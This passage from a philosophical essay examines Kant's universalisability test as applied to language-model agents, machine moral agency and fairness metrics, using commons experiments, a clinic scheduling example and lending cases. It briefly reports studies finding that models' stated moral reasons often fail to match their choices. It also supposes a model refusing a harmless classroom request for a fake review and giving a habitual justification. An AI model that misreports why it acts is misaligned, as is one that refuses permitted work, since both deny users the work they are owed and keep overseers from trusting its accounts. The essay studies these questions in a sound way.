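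Some agents make universalising arguments unasked in the conversations. In one, a DeepSeek agent tells a GPT-4o-mini agent who has caught 20 tons that the lake will suffer if they all increase their catches. The GPT-4o-mini agent agrees, and offers to take 10 tons next month if everyone else does. It has moved from "what if everyone did that?" to a conditional maxim, and its catch did fall. But here too the argument came with a number, because the DeepSeek agent had also proposed the figure of 10 tons.

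The agents in these groups differ in ability or in what they want, but they all earn the same for each ton, and none has greater needs or more power than the others. More recent work is about the institutions such groups might set up. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which uses a GovSim commons, cites studies of elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among language-model agents.

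### Whether a model's argument explains its choice

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (March 2026) give a reason to doubt that a model's universalising argument causes what the model then does. They studied more than 600 answers from 13 models to six moral dilemmas, including one about stolen food and one about a broken promise. Other language models sorted the answers into Kohlberg's stages. About 86% fell into the two highest stages, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles, compared with roughly 20% of human answers. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to play a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

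Some models justified their choices with principles from the highest stages, but the choices themselves fitted lower stages, such as following convention or the law. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling. It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in the largest models trained for reasoning. For most models, reasons and choices broadly agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

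Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, but people can make the same choice for reasons from any stage. A man may refuse to steal a drug because he fears prison or because he respects the chemist's rights. Assigning a stage to the choice alone, as this measure does, therefore involves some guesswork, which may explain part of the mismatch. Kasat and colleagues also did not count universalising arguments separately, so their figures do not show how often a model gives an argument about what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

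Their result still matters for interpreting such arguments. If a model acts against its principle, the principle did not decide the act. If it acts in line with the principle, the principle may have decided the act, or training may have produced both. Suppose a model refuses to write a fake restaurant review and explains that nobody could trust reviews if everyone faked them. The argument is sound, but the model might have refused only because its training discouraged fake reviews. One could check by asking it for a fake review to use in a class on spotting fakes, since it would do no damage if everyone wrote fake reviews for that purpose. If the model still refused and gave the same explanation, the explanation would seem to be something it says out of habit rather than its reason for refusing.

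In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. Some instructions asked for reasons before the decision, and others asked for the decision first. Writing out reasons first affected what the models chose. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

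The reasons models gave beforehand also tracked their choices better than the reasons they gave afterwards, which appealed more to good consequences. An argument given before an act is therefore better evidence than one given after it. But Samway and colleagues say they cannot establish causality, and universalisation was not among the 16 types of reason they counted.

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) summarised the reasons that models gave in five dilemmas, but did not treat these as "hidden psychological causes". They recommend repeating each dilemma with one relevant feature changed. The story of John's hook would suit this well, because a researcher can vary how many people want the hook while its actual effects stay the same. If a model's approval fell once so many people wanted the hook that the fish would start to die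 if they all used it, that would be better evidence of universalising than any explanation the model gave. People can also endorse an explanation too easily. When Levine and colleagues asked volunteers why acts such as hitting someone were wrong, 52% found "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" convincing, though 90% accepted the obvious answer that the act harmed someone.

### Universalising in developers' guidance

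At least one developer, Anthropic, recommends universalising to its models. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. It commends ideals related to universalisation: the golden rule, veils of ignorance, and asking which policies one would want a broader class of agents to follow in a situation like one's own.

These ideals can give different answers. Parfit's hotel owner fails the golden rule and the veil of ignorance, but he could happily recommend his policy to all hotel owners. Someone also has to decide what counts as a situation like one's own, which is the problem of relevant descriptions again. The list may help a model notice that it is favouring one side if the model treats the ideals as considerations to weigh. The list is less useful as a procedure, because a model that applied all three ideals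 to the hotel owner would still have to decide which to follow.

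## Machines without needs, acting for unequal people

A developer who asks a model which policies it would want similar agents to follow assumes that the question makes sense for a machine. Kant wrote his test for beings with wills, and his argument that they should help others also relies on their having needs themselves. A machine may have neither a will nor needs.

### Freedom and temptation

Powers thought that a machine might suit Kant's ethics better than people do, because it has no weakness of will and would do whatever it worked out it ought to do. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that for Kant, a person is autonomous because he can choose the moral law over opposing inclinations. A machine has no inclinations, so it never makes this choice. They conclude that it has no will in Kant's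 sense and that the people who design it remain responsible for what it does.

This argument seems to prove too much, since Kant also describes a holy will, such as God's, which temptation cannot affect. He says that "ought" is out of place for such a will because it already wants what the law requires, but that the law still holds for it. So a lack of temptation does not by itself show that a being has no will.

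Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on freedom. They argue that people can set their impulses aside and act for a reason, but a machine cannot go beyond its commands. Its rules are hypothetical imperatives, which programmers choose in order to please users. The machine's acts therefore conform to duty but have no moral worth, like those of a merchant who is honest only to protect his profits. They think even a categorical imperative would become hypothetical once programmed into a machine, because it would then be another instruction for reaching a goal.

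Their description fits a program with handwritten rules better than it fits a language model, which developers train on text and feedback. But that training also comes from outside the model, so this difference does not make the model free. A more serious difficulty is that Kant thought human actions have natural causes too. He placed freedom beyond anything we can observe, so an engineer who traces a machine's output to its causes has not shown that it is unfree, any more than a neurologist can show this about a person. But each of us is conscious of being bound by the moral law, and nobody has a comparable reason to think that a scheduling program is.

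### Tonkens's dilemma

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that engineers would violate Kant's ethics if they succeeded in building a Kantian moral agent. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents the argument as a dilemma. A machine that is not free is not a Kantian moral agent, but if it is free, its makers have created a rational being merely as a means to their own ends, which Kant's ethics forbids. They would also owe it respect, rights and a status like that of a human being, which Tonkens assumes they don't want to grant. A free agent can also act wrongly, whereas he takes the goal of machine ethics to be a robot that never does.

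White replies that Kant's ethics requires us to create fully autonomous machines and to give the right kinds of machine human rights. His comparison of engineers to parents weakens Tonkens's charge. A farming couple who have a child partly for help with the harvest do not use her merely as a means if they raise her to choose her own life. Likewise, an engineer could build a free machine for a purpose and then let it refuse. But few hospitals would buy a scheduling program that might choose to stop scheduling. Tonkens's argument is therefore strongest against machines that are free but still have to serve, and the simplest way to avoid it is to build machines that are not free.

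### Constraint without agency

Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that machines are not moral agents but argues that people can still align them with Kant's principles. Sanwoolu proposes treating machines as "morally constrained" instead of morally accountable. A child who tells the truth only because her parents forbid lying is not yet a full moral agent, but her action agrees with a moral principle. Similarly, a machine could form maxims, test them and act on the results without any sense of duty.

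This reply works if the test is meant to sort acts into permissible and impermissible ones. It does not work on O'Neill's later reading, where the test mainly identifies acts with moral worth, because a machine's acts would have none.

Sanwoolu relies on the Formula of Universal Law because Kant's other formulas refer to humanity and autonomy, which machines lack. Sanwoolu assumes, as Kant did, that all the formulas give the same results, but a machine that used only the Formula of Universal Law would approve the maxim of Parfit's segregationist hotel owner.

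The machine also has to put acts into words. Sanwoolu asked Gemini, Google's language model, about a man called Harry who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first produced the maxim of using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and rejected it because resources would run out if everyone did this. When Sanwoolu asked for other maxims, Gemini's answer included the possibility that Harry might use the oven because he cannot afford a better one, a maxim that it said might pass or fail "depending on how it's framed".

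Sanwoolu considers Gemini's mention of poverty a sign that transformers, the neural networks behind language models, can serve the function of practical judgement. A transformer uses the surrounding words to distinguish "speak no lies" from "he lies down", much as a person uses context to see what kind of case she is facing. But telling two senses of a word apart is much easier than deciding whether Harry's poverty belongs in his maxim, a question Gemini's answer left open. Sanwoolu also points out that the answer appealed to bad consequences, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in Harry's will.

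### Whose maxim is tested

Suppose a hospital buys a program that offers scarce appointments to the patients most likely to turn up. The developer's maxim is to sell such programs in order to make a profit, and the hospital's is to use one in order to waste fewer appointments. If Manna and Nath are right, the program has only the purposes people give it, so it has a rule but no maxim of its own.

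The practical reading of the test gives no verdict on a rule without a purpose. A private clinic might run the same program to push unreliable patients onto other clinics. If every clinic did this, none would be left to take them, so the clinic's maxim fails. The hospital's maxim passes, because appointments would still be saved if every hospital acted on it. The two programs may make identical decisions, and nobody could tell the maxims apart by inspecting the code.

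Testing only the developer's maxim would miss wrongs committed by other people. A borrower who does not intend to repay might ask a language model to write his loan application. The developer does nothing wrong by offering a writing tool, and the model cannot detect the lie, but the borrower's maxim still fails the universalisability test.

It seems best for each person to test the maxim behind their own decisions, including decisions about what a machine will do. A developer's maxim would be "in circumstances C, I will have my system do A in order to achieve P". This fits Chakraborty and Bhuyan's view that designers remain responsible. But the developer of a general-purpose model settles its rules long before she knows the circumstances. "Write loan applications for whoever asks" covers both honest borrowers and cheats, so it is what Parfit calls a mixed maxim. Parfit would test each act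 separately, but the developer makes a single decision that covers a million requests.

### Borrowed needs

Kant's argument for mutual aid applies to agents who may need help, and Olson's proof against never helping fails when the agent needs no help. Machines do need electricity, spare parts and engineers, but Herman's argument depends on ends that an agent cannot rationally give up, and a scheduling program could let somebody switch it off without being irrational. Even if the program had such ends, it could will a law by which machines and engineers helped one another and ignored patients, as the caste member ignored everyone outside his caste.

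Chakraborty and Bhuyan say that artificial agents exist to serve human needs. Perhaps a machine could therefore use those needs in place of its own and work out which laws the people it serves could will. It would first have to learn what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines learn people's preferences from their behaviour while remaining uncertain about those preferences. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects that this treats people as bundles of preferences, when they are agents who set their own ends.

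In Wright's example, a patient refuses a treatment she knows would be good for her, because she is afraid of the pain. A machine that satisfied preferences might infer she really wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. A Kantian machine would assume that she wills her own happiness, but not that she has willed the treatment. It would respect her refusal and try to help her with her fear.

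If machines borrow people's ends in this way, inequality between those people affects the test again. A private assistant that serves one rich patient borrows his security along with his needs, and he could will a law by which doctors help only those who pay. A program that serves all of a hospital's patients would have to look for a law that every one of them could will, which is Parfit's revised formula rather than Kant's test. Somebody therefore has to decide whose needs the machine borrows, and this decision may determine whether a maxim passes before the machine tests it.

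Borrowing also changes how much choice a duty to help allows. People are allowed to choose when to help partly because they have lives of their own, but a scheduling program has no plans of its own to give up. If there is any choice, it belongs to the people who pay for the program and could spend the money on something else.

### One policy in many copies

A person who asks "what if everyone did that?" has to imagine everyone following the same rule, whereas 400 hospitals running the same program already have 400 copies following one rule. Forschler objected that nobody ever chooses for everyone, but a developer who writes the rule for every copy comes close to doing so.

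This makes some threshold cases easier. Suppose a side street can take 30 cars an hour, and a navigation app sends all 100 of its users down it because each of them would save a minute. The developer can see the resulting jam in the traffic data instead of having to imagine it. The people who crossed the lawn had to trust one another to obey the dice or wait for somebody to organise a rota, but she can program the app to send only three drivers in ten down the street, and every copy will apply that rule.

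But the copies are not everyone. If a rival's app still sends all its users down the side street, the street jams regardless. Counting only the copies can also hide free-riding. Delivery robots that never give way on the pavement can all follow that rule successfully while there are few of them, because they seldom meet and pedestrians step aside. If pedestrians followed it too, nobody would get past anybody. The maxim is about using a pavement, so "everyone" has to include pedestrians.

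When many institutions use copies of the same program, people also lose the protection that variety gave them. If one bank in ten refuses contract workers, they can try the other nine, but if all ten use the same program, they have nowhere else to go. Every bank then follows the same rule, a situation we would otherwise only imagine when applying Kant's test.

### A clinic that fills its appointments

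Suppose a clinic has 60 appointments a week and 100 patients with equally serious conditions. Fifty of the patients live nearby and own cars, and they keep 90% of their appointments. The other 50 live on an estate two bus rides away and often work shifts, and they keep 60%. To waste as few appointments as possible, the program offers them to every nearby patient and to ten estate patients chosen at random. The table compares this with a lottery, and with a lottery plus free transport that raises the estate patients' attendance to 85%.

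| Rule | Offers to nearby patients | Offers to estate patients | Expected visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest to attend | 50 | 10 | 51 |
| Lottery | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Lottery with free transport | 30 | 30 | 52.5 |

Every clinic could follow the first rule and achieve its purpose, so there is no contradiction in conception. The clinic's director can probably will it as a law too, since she lives nearby and has a car. She might lose the car, but she would still have a one-in-five chance of an offer each week. Herman's argument is weak against laws that, like this one, provide a little help.

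The rule also keeps the estate patients at a disadvantage. Someone who gets no appointment has no chance to improve her attendance record, so the same reason for passing her over will apply next year. Her illness may also make her miss shifts and lose the money for a car. The last row shows that much of the difference between the two groups came from the buses. With transport, the clinic could treat both groups alike and see more patients than before, though somebody would have to pay the drivers. Testing only the first rule for consistency does not require a developer to consider transport.

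### Kantian fairness metrics

Computer scientists detect such patterns with fairness metrics, formulas that compare how a program treats different people or groups. In *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, Mougan and Brand (2023) want to ground these metrics in Kant, and rely mainly on the Formula of Humanity. They call a metric utilitarian if it counts a program's errors, and deontological if it uses only the program's decisions. In a survey they cite, 12 of 14 group metrics count errors.

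One metric Mougan and Brand favour is demographic parity, which requires each group to have the same chance of an offer. The clinic's first rule fails it because nearby patients have a 100% chance and estate patients have 20%. Equal opportunity, which they class as utilitarian, compares those chances only among patients who would have turned up. The first rule fails this metric too, while the lottery satisfies both.

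A program that predicts attendance better could satisfy one metric and fail the other. Suppose it knew exactly who would attend, 45 nearby patients and 30 from the estate, and drew 60 names from these 75. Everyone who would attend has an 80% chance of an offer, so the program satisfies equal opportunity. But 72% of nearby patients get an offer and only 48% of estate patients do, so it fails demographic parity. Equal opportunity, unlike demographic parity, treats the bus journey's effect on attendance as given, which supports Mougan and Brand's preference.

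They also argue, on practical grounds, that to check equal opportunity the clinic would have to know whether the patients it turned away would have come. A bank would have to lend to people it had refused, to see whether they repaid.

Another metric on their deontological list, individual fairness, requires a program to treat similar people similarly:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here f is a patient's chance of an offer, d measures how different two patients are, and L is a constant that limits how much their chances may differ for a given d. If d is the difference in attendance, a nearby patient and an estate patient are 0.3 apart and their chances differ by 0.8, so the first rule passes whenever L is at least 2.67. If d is the difference in medical need, the two patients are 0 apart and the rule fails for every L. The designer therefore decides the result by choosing d, which is the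 problem of relevant descriptions in mathematical form.

It is also doubtful that demographic parity is especially Kantian. Mougan and Brand object to judging individuals as members of groups, but demographic parity compares groups, and they admit that meeting a quota is not enough. The clinic could satisfy demographic parity by giving the estate patients all the appointments at six in the morning, before the first bus runs. The problem would show up in a metric based on who actually saw a doctor, but not in one based only on decisions.

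Mougan and Brand's real cases show more clearly what the Formula of Humanity adds. One comes from an investigation of US mortgage decisions by the news site The Markup. A lender refused a Black couple in North Carolina because one of them was a contract worker, although they had high credit scores and large savings and already paid more in rent than they would have paid on the mortgage. Every lender could refuse contract workers and still avoid the defaults it feared, so the rule passes the test for contradictions in conception. Mougan and Brand argue that respect for the couple as ends in themselves required the lender to consider their whole situation.

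Their other case is the program that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to grade school leavers in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams. It relied partly on each school's past results, so an outstanding pupil at a weak school could get a lower grade than she deserved, even though the program applied the same method to every school.

### Public law before private judgement

The clinic's director could reasonably argue for filling appointments, and the estate patients could reasonably argue for an equal chance of getting one. Wright extends Kant's argument for entering a state to cover machines when people reasonably disagree about rights. Wright argues that, under the Kantian priority of right, a machine should follow legitimate public law rather than anyone's private ethical judgement, including its developer's.

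It also takes priority over popular opinion. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online study, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. They tended to favour high-status people over low-status people, and fit people over large ones. Wright objects that a car built on these preferences would not treat people as equals.

Wright applies the idea to Philippa Foot's trolley problem. About 85% of people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. About 90% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this also kills one to save five. On Wright's account, the law already forbids killing the large man to help others, so a robot on the bridge must not push him, whatever its maker thinks about saving lives. The trolley's driver, however, has a legal duty of care to the five as well as a duty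 not to kill the one. The law does not specify which duty prevails, so the driver may turn the trolley to reduce the harm.

For cases like the driver's, Wright would have a machine work out consistent sets of the applicable legal duties and choose between them by a principle of justice. Only if that failed could it use an ethical principle such as minimising harm, and it would still need a reasonable legal argument for its choice. Wright distinguishes such a machine from one that merely avoids liability, which might ignore unenforced just laws and obey enforced unjust ones.

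This explanation of why people won't push the large man is not fully convincing. They would probably refuse even on an island with no courts. The answer could also change with the law. If a legislature allowed people to push bystanders off bridges to save lives, Wright would have to say that the law violated the victims' equality. Wright makes an exception for laws that clearly violate equality, such as a constitution that sets up castes, and a law requiring hotels to turn away Black travellers would surely qualify. But many white voters under segregation did not find this clear, and a machine would need its own moral judgement to recognise the violation they missed.

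In the clinic's case, a legislature could require every hospital to allocate appointments by medical need and to provide transport. Every copy of the program would then follow a rule that patients had some part in making and could enforce in court, which would partly meet Horkheimer's demand for institutions that serve everyone. But if the law forbids only discrimination by race or sex, the rule about attendance may be legal. The priority of right would then not help the estate patients, because it settles disputes about rights and they would have no legal right to a lift. Paying for one would be a matter of beneficence, and the director would have to decide with little help from the law or the program.
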